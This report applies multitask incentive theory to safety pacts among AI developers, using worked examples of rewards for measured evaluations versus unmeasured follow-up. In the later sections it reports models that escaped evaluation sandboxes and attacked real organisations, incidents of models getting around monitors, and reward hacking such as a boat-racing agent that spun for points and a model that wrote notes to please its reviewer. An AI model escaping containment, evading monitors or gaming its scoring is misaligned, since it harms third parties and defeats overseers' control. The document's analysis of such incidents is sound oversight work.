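# Rewarding AI developers for safety work that can be measured: what multitask incentive theory implies

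## What does it mean to reward AI developers for safety work that can be checked?

Multitask incentive theory studies how to reward people and firms that have several duties when others can measure only some of them. Its standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its best-known result is that a strong reward for a measurable duty can draw effort away from the duties nobody can measure. Sometimes the loss is so large that the best contract offers no reward for performance at all, even for duties that can be measured well.

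AI developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, face a version of this problem when they promise one another to do safety work. This report calls such an agreement a pact, whether or not a government joins it. The signatories can reward or penalize only work that somebody can check, and much of the work that makes a model safe leaves little to check. A pact may therefore lead companies to do more of the checkable work and less of the rest. This may not happen if, for instance, the checkable work makes the rest easier. The outcome depends on the terms of the pact and on what the companies would have done without it.

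### Hidden effort, and the difference between seeing and proving

Economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives as examples a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, and a company's board and its chief executive. The agent finds the work a burden, at least beyond some point, and decides how much of it to do. The principal sees only part of what the agent does. The rest is hidden effort, where "effort" covers any choice the agent makes about the work.

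An AI developer might report that it has looked into whether its new model could help someone break into a computer network. The published paragraph could read the same whether two people spent an afternoon on the question or ten people spent a month.

Results alone can't establish whether a developer worked carefully, because luck also affects them. In the basic model in *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's economics prize, the principal's benefit equals the contribution of the agent's action plus random noise. A developer whose models cause no serious harm in a given year may have worked carefully or may have been lucky, so a pact that paid for harmless years would pay for a good deal of luck.

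Something is observable if the other parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the agreement, such as a court or an arbitrator. According to the Academy's survey, even a principal who sees everything may be unable to enforce the right action, because it can be hard to describe that action fully in advance, and a court may be unable to establish afterwards which action the agent took. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives an example of the first difficulty. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and nobody can say beforehand which will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. Both sides can see the problem, but the mine may still be within its rights to deliver ash-heavy coal.

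Rival AI developers also see a fair amount of each other, since their staff change employers and use each other's products. Suppose engineers at one company learn that managers at a competitor routinely brush aside the worries of their own safety team. That is observable. To prove it they would need internal messages that they do not have, and an agreed standard for what counts as brushing a worry aside. Whether a company has hired an external auditor is verifiable, because a signed engagement letter settles it. (Hiring one by the end of 2026 is among the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) for the voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI firms that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.)

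### A measured task and an unmeasured one

Completing and publishing safety evaluations is one kind of safety work that can be measured. In an evaluation, staff test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon, or whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. An outsider can count the published evaluations, read them and perhaps rerun a few. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the safe model people want.

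The unmeasured task is following up carefully on ambiguous warning signs that no test was built to catch. Suppose an engineer reading the logs of a training run for an unrelated reason notices that the model opened a file it didn't need during a routine job. This could be a harmless quirk or an early sign of a model that looks for ways around its limits. Finding out may take a skilled person away from other work for three weeks, and most such investigations will turn up nothing.

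The search for warning signs is hard for outsiders to measure because a careful search that finds nothing looks much like no search at all. Signatories could require each company to log the oddities it has investigated, and count the entries, but the count would be a second proxy, and a company could fill the log with trivial oddities that take ten minutes each. Signatories cannot list the warning signs in advance either. If a sign can be described precisely enough to put in a contract, somebody can probably write a test for it, and checking for it becomes part of the measured work.

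Both tasks need the same scarce specialists. Economists call two tasks substitutes in cost if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. A specialist who spends the week on evaluations has no time to investigate an odd log file, which suggests the tasks are substitutes. But a specialist who has run a hundred evaluations may recognise odd behaviour faster, which suggests they are complements. Much of the argument over pacts depends on which effect is larger.

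### Who is the principal when rivals sign?

It is obvious who wants the work and who does it when a manager employs someone, but less so in a pact among rivals. Each developer is an agent, since it does its own safety work and decides how. The signatories together are the principal, since each wants the others to do that work, because a disaster at one laboratory can hurt the public and bring suspicion or hasty regulation on all of them. Every company is therefore both an agent and part of the principal, and may be tempted to argue for measures on which it already does well.

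Payments among the signatories, such as $5 million from one developer to another, leave the group no richer or poorer, so the group has to look at joint surplus, which is everybody's benefits minus everybody's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model works the same way. The fixed part of a payment only divides the surplus, while the part that depends on performance changes what the agent does and therefore the size of the surplus.

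Groups that act as their own principal also face an older problem. If the members of a team share a joint result and can measure only the total, anyone who slacks bears a fraction of the loss and keeps all the saved effort. The Academy's survey describes Holmström's proof that sharing out the joint result always leaves such a team short of the best outcome. His remedy is an outside party who can take some of the result away from the whole team when the team falls short, and a government might play that part in a pact. The other solution is to measure each member separately, and published evaluations are attractive for this because each one has a company's name on it. Signatories therefore have good reason to want countable work, but the same reason makes it easy for them to rely on it too heavily.

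### What a reward can be

A reward is anything the developer values that depends on its measured work. The likely forms are these:

- Pooled money. The signatories pay into a fund, and the fund pays out according to the evaluations each has published.
- Access to shared resources, such as computing power or a common library of the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.
- Legal protection. A government that joins the pact could limit the liability of a company that has done the agreed tests, or assure it that cooperating with rivals on safety will not count as a breach of competition law.
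- Permission to proceed, under which a company may train or release its next model only after it has done the required evaluations.
- Public rankings, where the reward is standing with customers, recruits and regulators.

Unlike a payment, which can be any size, permission to proceed is either granted or withheld. For a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch, permission could easily be the strongest reward on the list, even though no money changes hands. In a ranking, one company can rise only if another falls. Holmström cautions in his lecture that comparing people who work together makes them cooperate less, or may lead them to collude. That warning would apply to AI developers, who ought to tell one another about strange results in their logs.

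The important quantity in every case is the power of the incentive, meaning how much the agent gains from one more unit of measured performance. The simplest contracts pay the agent a fixed sum *f* plus an amount *k* for each unit, and *k* is the power. Power does not depend on the size of the whole payment, so a pact could pay every member $50 million a year for joining and still be low-powered if a further evaluation earned only another $10,000.

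A fixed obligation works differently. It sets a required minimum and pays nothing for exceeding it. Suppose that a pact takes one of three forms: $10,000 for each published evaluation, $500,000 for each, or a requirement of 20 a year with a $5 million penalty for any shortfall. For a company deciding whether to do one more, the gain is:

| Terms of the pact | Gain from the 20th evaluation | Gain from the 21st |
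|---|---|---|
| Weak reward | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Strong reward | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Fixed obligation of 20 | $5 million | nothing |

If each evaluation costs the company $200,000 in staff time and computing, the strong reward makes it worth running as many as it can staff. The weak reward covers only 5% of the cost, so it changes the decision only for evaluations the company was already close to running. The fixed obligation gives the company a strong incentive to publish the required twenty evaluations and no incentive to publish more. After the twentieth, the company can send its specialists back to the log files without losing anything, but the pact gives it no reason to do so.

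### Why so many people earn a fixed wage

Multitask incentive theory grew out of the puzzle of why anyone would choose a weak reward on purpose. In the older models, the agent had one task, and the only good reason to weaken an incentive was risk, because someone whose pay depends on results has to live with bad luck as well as good. According to the Academy's survey, the less noisy the measure and the less the agent minds risk, the more closely pay should track results. In the limit, the agent resembles a franchisee who pays a set fee and keeps every further dollar.

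Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage rather than rewarding measured performance, and that incentives inside firms look weak compared with those in markets. In fast food, for example, franchisees who ran a McDonald's or a Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also noted that home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common and frustrating, such a clause would be easy to write, and commercial construction contracts commonly include one.

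Holmstrom and Milgrom start their explanation with a debate then under way in America over whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, as the one-task models predict. Opponents expected teachers to drop what standardised tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the basic skills that the tests do measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

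When a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work. If the parts compete for the same hours, paying less for the measurable part may be the only way to protect the part nobody can measure. So opponents of paying teachers by test scores could be right to prefer a fixed salary, even if the tests measure basic skills very well. Similarly, a bonus for speed would lead a home builder to neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which commercial buyers can specify and monitor better than homeowners can.

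A fixed salary protects creative teaching only if teachers do some of it without extra pay, which Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume. The question for AI is how much a company would follow up warning signs if no pact rewarded it for doing so, whether because it fears an accident or because its engineers care. If it would do none of this work, a strong reward for evaluations can't draw effort away from it, and the case against the reward fails. If it would do a lot, a careless reward could do real damage by drawing that effort away.

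Holmström has since become more wary of strong incentives. In the lecture, he says that inside firms it is typically best to avoid high-powered incentives, and sometimes best to drop pay for performance altogether. He points to the bank Wells Fargo, where sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. An MIT Sloan summary of his remarks includes an example closer to safety, the Gulf oil spill, where he suggested that excessive rewards for output may have led to safety compromises.

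### From the AI system to the company that builds it

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, they treated the AI system, rather than the developer, as the agent and the system's designer as the principal. They compared the reward function, the rule that tells a system in training how good each outcome is, to an employment contract. No contract covers every contingency, for reasons that include the cost of drafting, the limits of foresight and facts that no enforcer can verify, and they argued that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

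Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then applied the lesson of the teacher to AI design. A designer who asks a robot for coffee thinks of one task, but the robot must also avoid harming anyone in the break room. Similarly, a designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but consideration for other drivers is much harder to score. They concluded that designers may do better to reward speed less than they could, and in some cases to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward entirely.

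A pact treats the company as the agent, and in one respect the theory fits a company better than it fits an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that an AI system, unlike a human agent, does not start with interests of its own. In principle it shares the designer's goal, and conflict arises only because the reward as written departs from what the designer wanted. A company has shareholders, competitors and a payroll, so its interests can clearly differ from those of the other signatories.

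They also pointed out that human contracts are helped by people's expectation of being held responsible for harms the contract doesn't mention. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract never mentions, because she can expect to answer to a court, her employer or her own conscience if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such expectation. An AI developer is much more like the person. It can lose a lawsuit, or its best researchers, over a warning sign that no pact required it to investigate, so it may still do a good deal of what a pact leaves out.

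An AI developer, however, is more like a franchisee than a schoolteacher or a salaried manager, because it owns its models and reputation and sells its products in a market. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee who looks after someone else's assets should get a fixed wage, but a contractor who owns the assets should face strong rewards for output, since otherwise he may put too much effort into the assets and produce too little. The case for paying teachers a fixed wage therefore does not extend to AI companies without further argument.

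## Why can a reward for one duty reduce work on another?

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an agent who has two tasks, only the first of which the principal can measure. The agent might be a schoolteacher, a builder or an AI developer. They derive a formula for the best reward, which can be large, small or zero depending on the agent's costs.

### The agent's choice

The measured work is t₁ and the unmeasured work is t₂. For an AI developer, t₁ could be published evaluations and t₂ the careful follow-up of warning signs. The principal sees only a signal, which equals t₁ plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². A noisier measure has a larger σ². Pay is a fixed sum *f* plus a reward *k* for each unit of the signal.

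The work costs the agent C(t₁, t₂), net of any benefit it gets from the work apart from the reward. A developer that fears an accident benefits from investigating a strange log file, so the first hours of that work can have a negative net cost, which is how the model accounts for unpaid effort.

The agent may also dislike risk, to a degree *r*. If *r* is zero, the agent is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a coin toss for $2 million or nothing, and the higher *r* is, the smaller the sure sum it would accept instead of the toss. Holmstrom and Milgrom choose a form of risk aversion and a bell-shaped error that together make the burden of risk easy to write down, as a deduction of ½rk²σ². The agent's payoff is then:

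f + k·t₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½·r·k²·σ²

Doubling the reward quadruples the deduction for risk. But the deduction does not depend on how much work the agent does, so it has no influence on effort once the contract is signed. The agent does measured work until one more unit would cost as much as it pays, and unmeasured work until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to the agent itself. With C₁ and C₂ for the marginal costs of the two tasks (the cost of one more unit of each), the two conditions are:

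C₁ = k and C₂ = 0

These hold if the agent does at least some of both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider only linear pay, though a contract could also include bonuses, thresholds or ceilings. They justify this with their 1987 result that the best contract is linear in the final total if the agent can adjust its effort continuously and watch its results accumulate. They think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where results build up from steady effort. A reward per published evaluation fits that description fairly well, but permission to launch a model fits it badly because it is all or nothing.

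### The best reward for the measured task

Suppose the principal raises *k* just enough to get one more unit of measured work. That unit changes the marginal cost of the unmeasured task, C₂, by C₁₂. The tasks are substitutes in cost if C₁₂ is positive and complements if it is negative. Each unit of unmeasured work the agent drops lowers C₂ by C₂₂, so the agent drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units to bring C₂ back to zero. This ratio is the rate of diversion. If one more evaluation displaces half a unit of follow-up, the ratio is one half.

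Joint surplus changes in three ways. The extra unit of measured work brings the principal a benefit of B₁ and costs the agent *k*, because the agent works up to the point where marginal cost equals the reward. The lost unmeasured work costs the principal B₂ for each unit. The agent loses nothing on those units, since it was already indifferent about the last of them. Leaving risk aside, the gain is:

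B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − k

Raising *k* also makes the agent bear more risk. How much depends on how far *k* has to rise to get one more unit, and that depends on how steeply marginal cost climbs. Doing more measured work raises its own marginal cost by C₁₁, but dropping some unmeasured work brings that cost back down by C₁₂²/C₂₂. The added burden of risk per unit is therefore rkσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂). Setting the gain equal to this burden and solving for *k* gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation (7):

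k = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If C₁₂ is zero, the tasks don't interact, and the numerator is B₁, as in the older one-task models. The numerator is positive only if the diversion rate is smaller than B₁/B₂. So if a unit of follow-up is worth twice as much to the other signatories as an evaluation, any reward for evaluations does harm when each extra evaluation displaces more than half a unit of follow-up.

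The numerator can also be negative, in which case the best contract would fine the agent for useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that such a fine fails if the agent can lower its measured performance without effort. A developer can do that by running an evaluation and not publishing it. The best workable reward is then zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

The denominator reflects noise and risk, and a large company probably cares little about either. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars will not worry about whether an auditor accepts 19 of its evaluations or 21. Holmstrom and Milgrom answer a version of this objection by arguing that risk aversion is not essential. If the agent can waste resources on inflating the measure, the principal has to weigh that waste against the real work a reward brings, and with a suitable cost of manipulation the best reward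 is exactly the same as under risk aversion. Developers would have many ways to inflate the measure, such as splitting one evaluation into five.

The evidence for the noise term is weak. Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reviewed studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising, and did not reliably find weaker incentives where results were noisier. The numerator matters more for a pact anyway, because outsiders can count published evaluations quite accurately.

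### A worked example

In an example made up for this report, a developer chooses how much measured and unmeasured safety work to do. Its cost is half the sum of the squares of the two efforts, plus 0.5 times the product of the efforts. The 0.5 is C₁₂, which is positive, so the tasks are substitutes. The developer values each unit of either task at 4, perhaps because safer models bring fewer lawsuits and happier staff. The other signatories gain 3 from each unit of measured work and 6 from each unit of unmeasured work.

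With no reward, the developer does 2.67 units of each task. The others, thinking only about evaluations, might reason that an evaluation is worth 3 to them and so offer a reward of 3. If evaluations were the developer's only task and the count were exact, that would be the ideal reward. With two tasks it has this result:

| | No reward | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured work | 2.67 | 6.67 |
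| Unmeasured work | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Benefit to the others | 24 | 24 |
| Developer's own benefit minus its cost | 10.67 | 4.67 |
| Joint surplus | 34.67 | 28.67 |

Under the pact, the others get the same benefit from the developer's work as before, because they gained four units worth 3 each and lost two units worth 6 each. The developer spends 6 more than the work is worth to it, so the group as a whole is worse off by 6. The developer doesn't mind, because the others pay it 20 for the measured work. The pact would still look like a success, since the developer now does two and a half times as much measured work.

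In this example the best reward is zero. Equation (7) gives 3 − 6 × 0.5 = 0, with no noise to consider. It comes out at exactly zero only because the numbers balance, and small changes to them give quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Work with no reward (measured, unmeasured) | Best reward | Work with the best reward (measured, unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67, 2.67 | 0 | 2.67, 2.67 |
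| Others gain 2 per unmeasured unit instead of 6 | 2.67, 2.67 | 2 | 5.33, 1.33 |
| The same, with a noisy measure | 2.67, 2.67 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| Interaction of −0.5 (complements) | 8, 8 | 6 | 16, 12 |
| Developer places no value on unmeasured work | 4, 0 | 3 | 7, 0 |

In the second row, the diversion is as large as before, but the others lose less from it. The third row has the same smaller loss and adds noise, with rσ² equal to 4/3, which doubles the denominator and halves the reward.

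When the two kinds of work are complements, the best reward is twice what the others gain from the measured work itself. Each extra unit of measured work also brings half a unit of unmeasured work, worth another 3 to them. So a weak reward is not automatically the cautious choice. If evaluations make follow-up easier, a pact that offers little reward for evaluations also gets less follow-up.

In the last row, the tasks are again substitutes, but the developer sees no benefit for itself in unmeasured work. It therefore does none, with or without a pact, so there is no unmeasured work for a reward to draw effort away from, and the one-task answer of 3 is right. Equation (7) does not apply because it holds only when the agent does some of both tasks.

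Between the first row and the last, the value that the developer places on a unit of unmeasured work falls from 4 towards zero. The best reward stays at zero until that value reaches about 2.7, then jumps to 3. At that point the developer would do only about 0.9 units of unmeasured work without a reward, and the group does better to give up that small amount for a lot more measured work. If a developer values unmeasured work at more than about 2.7, a reward of 3 copied from a careless rival's terms lowers joint surplus, because it drives out unmeasured work that the developer was already doing. A pact that offers every member the same reward could therefore be right for one member and harmful for another.

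### When the best reward is none at all

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is a more extreme result. It covers their home builder, whose speed the customer can measure and whose courtesy and care the customer cannot. The best linear contract for this builder contains no reward for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Effort is perfectly substitutable. An hour is an hour, and the builder's cost depends only on the total number of hours and not on how he divides them.
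- The builder does some work without extra pay. Up to a certain number of hours he is content to work, and only beyond that does he need an incentive.
- The job has no value to the customer without the unmeasured part, however quickly the builder finishes.

Under a fixed wage, the builder works the hours he is content to work. He has no preference between the tasks, so he is willing to divide his time as the customer asks. The customer asks for the most valuable mixture, which includes some of each task.

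Adding even a small reward for speed leads the builder to move all his hours to finishing early, because an hour spent on detail is just as tiring and earns nothing. By the third assumption, the job is then worthless to the customer, although the work still tires the builder. With a larger reward he works more hours, but he spends them all on speed.

A penalty on speed fails too. The builder would drop the measured task and spend his hours on the other one, and the customer could have had the same result under a fixed wage by asking for it. So neither a reward nor a penalty can beat a fixed wage. This holds even when the builder is indifferent to risk, because the argument does not depend on his attitude to it.

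The proposition depends heavily on the builder's indifference. He follows the customer's wishes when he gains nothing either way, but a reward of one cent is enough to make him ignore them completely. Real agents respond less sharply. In a note to their companion result on employees and contractors, Holmstrom and Milgrom say that under a more general cost function the best reward for an employee would not necessarily be zero, though it would still be smaller than a contractor's. They also mention a rival explanation for the missing clauses in home building. Customers often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline.

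Prendergast (1999), in a survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, generalised the idea to predict that complex jobs will typically have no explicit pay for performance, because people in them can easily shift their activity from one part of the job to another.

The third assumption fits AI developers worst. An evaluation showing that a model can help a novice make a weapon is useful even if nobody at the company looks into an odd log file, because the company can delay the release or add safeguards. Published evaluations therefore have some value on their own, and Proposition 1 is not a good reason for a pact to leave them unrewarded. Equation (7) is a better guide because it allows for partial substitution and for measured work that is valuable in itself.

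### A measure can be accurate and still mislead

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts that pay the agent for something other than what the principal wants. Even a risk-neutral agent will not in general do the right thing under such a contract, and how well the contract works depends on how the measure relates to the principal's objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the problem as effort exerted in the wrong circumstances. The agent knows when its work would be valuable and the principal doesn't, so the agent works hardest when work raises the measure most.

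This report's second example shows the effect with only one task and no noise. Suppose an hour of evaluation work is always worth 3 to the other signatories. In half of all quarters, the developer can reuse old tests and produce three publishable evaluations an hour. In the other half, it has to build new tests and produces only one an hour. The developer knows which kind of quarter it is, but the other signatories see only the number of evaluations.

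If every hour produced two evaluations, a reward of 1.5 for each would pay the developer what its hours were worth. But because output is uneven, that reward pays 4.5 for an hour in the easy quarters and 1.5 in the hard ones. If the developer's cost is half the square of its hours, the best single reward is only 1.2, and it achieves 80% of the surplus that ideal pay would bring. The others count the evaluations perfectly, but they still have to weaken the reward because the count is a distorted measure of value.

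Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later made the distinction explicit, describing every performance measure in terms of its distortion and its risk. Equation (7) separates them in a similar way, since diversion lowers the numerator and noise raises the denominator. The signatories to a pact need a different remedy for each problem. Hiring auditors to check that each published evaluation took place reduces the noise in the count but doesn't address the work that the count leaves out.

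Signatories can also choose how to divide their checking among tasks. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), which does not assume linear pay, concludes that a principal with limited capacity to assess work should allocate that capacity according to how strongly the agent is tempted to shirk each task. Auditors applying this rule would focus on follow-up, where a company can most easily shirk, if they could find anything there to assess.

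### Do evaluations and follow-up compete?

One reason to call these duties substitutes is that few people can judge whether something odd is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this shortage affected the company. Anthropic trains its models partly on reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and some have flaws that let a model score well by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated review was flagging faulty environments faster than staff could filter or fix them, because a human had to decide on each flag. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

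This is a case of people following up warning signs under pressure, and it looks much as the theory would predict. But the pressure at Anthropic came from the rapid production of new training environments, much of it capability work, not from a reward for evaluations. The episode supports the claim that human judgement is scarce, but it doesn't show how much of that judgement an extra evaluation would use up.

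Evaluations also create follow-up work. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got around monitors and guardrails, mostly in internal testing and without known harm. Even at one hour each, investigating 20,000 incidents would take ten specialists about a year. The specialists who design the next evaluations are among the people best able to do this work.

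Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates that running evaluations and reading their transcripts are separate tasks. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while working on hacking exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and Anthropic looked for similar cases. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only samples of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Under a pact that counted completed runs, Anthropic would have received full credit for all 141,006 runs in the July review, including the six in which its models attacked real companies.

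The same episode is also the best evidence that duties can be complements. Once Anthropic started looking, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and identified all three incidents by the second. The search was quick because the evaluations had left detailed records, and a company that had run no evaluations would have had nothing to search. The tools can also be reused. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape from an evaluation, then built a similar one for its training environments.

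Follow-up can also make evaluations easier or better. In a later post, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and says it has added tests based on what it learned. One is a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without leaving the permitted area. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recordings of past incidents. In the multitask model, the single number C₁₂ covers both directions, so if follow-up makes the next evaluation easier, evaluations also make follow-up easier.

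However, equation (7) leaves out some apparent complementarities. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that it includes interactions in the agent's costs but not in the principal's benefits. Suppose more evaluations turn up more strange behaviour, which makes follow-up more valuable to the public. This gives the developer no reason to follow up more unless it also gains, for instance because it would be liable for the harm, or unless the extra evaluations lower its cost of following up.

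The period over which a pact pays also matters, because the two tasks draw on the same hours within a single quarter, while the records and tools from that quarter's evaluations help mostly later. A developer chasing a quarterly payment would therefore see the tasks mainly as substitutes, while one planning for three years might see them as complements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out this delay because its agent chooses its efforts once. The type of evaluation matters too, since a test helps later investigators if it leaves a full, searchable record rather than only a score in a table.

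Anthropic's account also offers some evidence of how much follow-up a company does unprompted. In February 2026, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its scorers instead of doing the work, and discarded three days of training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. No pact rewarded either decision. These are one company's descriptions of its own conduct and are weak evidence about its rivals, but they suggest that at least one large developer does enough unrewarded follow-up that a badly chosen reward could reduce it.

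Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. So a developer can sometimes staff one kind of safety work from its product teams instead of from another kind of safety work, which would make C₁₂ smaller than the fixed pool of specialists suggests. But evaluations and follow-up both require judging whether a strange log file is dangerous, and product engineers may not be able to do that. Nobody seems to have measured how much follow-up an extra evaluation displaces. My best guess is that the two tasks are moderate substitutes over a few months and may be complements over a few years, which would justify a modest reward for evaluations and make a large one hard to defend.

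## What changes when the market already pays heavily for capability work?

Unlike a teacher on a fixed wage, an AI developer has others offering to pay it for time spent on something else. Its customers pay for capability work, meaning work that makes its models more able or more useful, and its investors pay for the prospect of more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

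The main objection to applying the fixed-wage result to AI companies is that the market already pays them for capability work. In Proposition 1, a fixed wage works because it leaves the builder indifferent between his tasks. A pact that pays nothing for safety work does not make a developer indifferent, because the market still pays for capability. If the developer's hours were as interchangeable as the builder's, it would spend all of them on whatever paid best. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that when tasks compete for an agent's time, nobody can predict the right strength of a reward without knowing all of the agent's tasks.

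### Adding capability work to the example

The earlier worked example had two safety tasks. This report's extension gives the same developer a third task, capability work, which pays it 5 per unit. As before, the developer values a unit of either safety task at 4, and the other signatories gain 3 from each unit of measured safety work and 6 from each unit of unmeasured work. With *c* for capability work, the cost is:

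C = ½(c² + t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5(c·t₁ + c·t₂ + t₁·t₂)

When capability work is added, the developer does 3.5 units of it and reduces each safety task from 2.67 units to 1.5. The signatories could respond by paying 1 for each unit of measured safety work, or by charging a fee of 1 on each unit of capability work, which would cut the pay for it to 4. The fee stays within the group, so it doesn't affect joint surplus directly.

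| | No pact | Reward of 1 for measured work | Capability pay cut to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured safety work | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Unmeasured safety work | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Benefit to the others | 13.5 | 15 | 18 |
| Developer's own benefit minus its cost | 14.75 | 14 | 14 |
| Joint surplus | 28.25 | 29 | 32 |

The objection is partly right. The best reward for measured work was zero in the two-task example, and here it is 1. In that example, each extra unit of measured work displaced half a unit of unmeasured work. Here it displaces a third of a unit each of unmeasured work and capability work, and the others lose nothing when capability work falls. They therefore gain 3 and lose 2 from each extra unit of measured work, and the best reward is the difference, which is still only a third of what the measured work is worth to them.

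Capability work may also harm the other signatories, for instance by making a serious accident more likely. If each unit harms them by 3, displacing a third of a unit is worth 1 to them, and the same calculation raises the reward to 2. A reward of 2 is best only among rewards that leave some unmeasured safety work in place. A reward of 4.5 gives slightly more joint surplus (21.5 against 20.75), although the developer then does no unmeasured safety work and only one unit of capability work. At that reward, the others are paying for evaluations mainly to displace capability work. A rule limiting capability work to 2 units does this far better, giving a joint surplus of 26 without any rewards.

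Limiting capability work does better than rewarding measured safety work because it raises both measured and unmeasured safety work. The reward doubles measured safety work but cuts unmeasured safety work by a third. In the table, the reward and the fee on capability work each leave the developer 0.75 worse off before any payments, but others gain 1.5 from the reward and 4.5 from the fee. Capping capability work at 2 units would have the same effect on the developer's work as the fee.

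Developers would probably still prefer the reward. After payments, the developer gets 17 under the reward, 12 under the fee and 14.75 with no pact. Companies that draft their own pact therefore have an obvious reason to pay one another for evaluations and charge no fee on capability work.

The example also overstates the case for limits, because it includes only what capability work earns the developer, and customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. Taken literally, it implies that the developer should do no capability work, because joint surplus keeps rising as the cap falls to zero. If customers gained 2 per unit beyond the price and there were no harm to others, the best cap would be 2 units. If they gained 3 or more, no cap would help. So the case for a limit depends on how much customers gain beyond the price, minus the harm to everyone else, and nobody has a good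 estimate of either.

### Employee or independent contractor?

Proposition 2 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper compares employment with contracting for the same job. The agent produces output, which the principal can measure with some error, and looks after an asset, such as a machine or a customer base. Nobody can measure how the agent's care changes the asset's value. In employment the principal owns the asset and keeps the change in value, while in contracting the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that some mixture of the two activities, within the hours the agent is content to work, is worth more than the best the parties could get from either alone.

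An employee should then get a fixed wage, because any reward for output would make him neglect the asset completely. A contractor would instead favour the asset he owns over output, so whenever contracting is the better arrangement, the contract rewards output. Without measurement error, a contractor who keeps the full value of his output does exactly the right work, which no employee does. As measurement gets noisier or the agent more averse to risk, employment becomes more attractive, because the contractor bears the risk on both his output and his asset, while an employee on a fixed wage bears none.

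An AI developer looks like the contractor because it owns its models and brand, and without a pact it will put most of its effort into them. If the other signatories want evaluations, they may have to pay well for them, as a customer pays a contractor for output.

But part of what the developer can damage belongs to other people, such as the systems its models might break into and the industry's reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a third activity that benefits the principal and not the agent, which an independent contractor won't do however much he is paid for his output. They use it to explain the marketing researcher Erin Anderson's finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered a lot. Following up a warning sign is often like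 this third activity, since most of the harm it prevents would fall on others.

So a developer is a contractor when it works on its own products, but closer to an employee looking after other people's assets when it works on shared safety. The signatories are rivals, however, and can't employ one another. I think the contractor comparison fits better overall, but that it supports strong rewards only for safety work that the developer would neglect anyway and whose measurement leaves little out.

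### What the market already pays for safety

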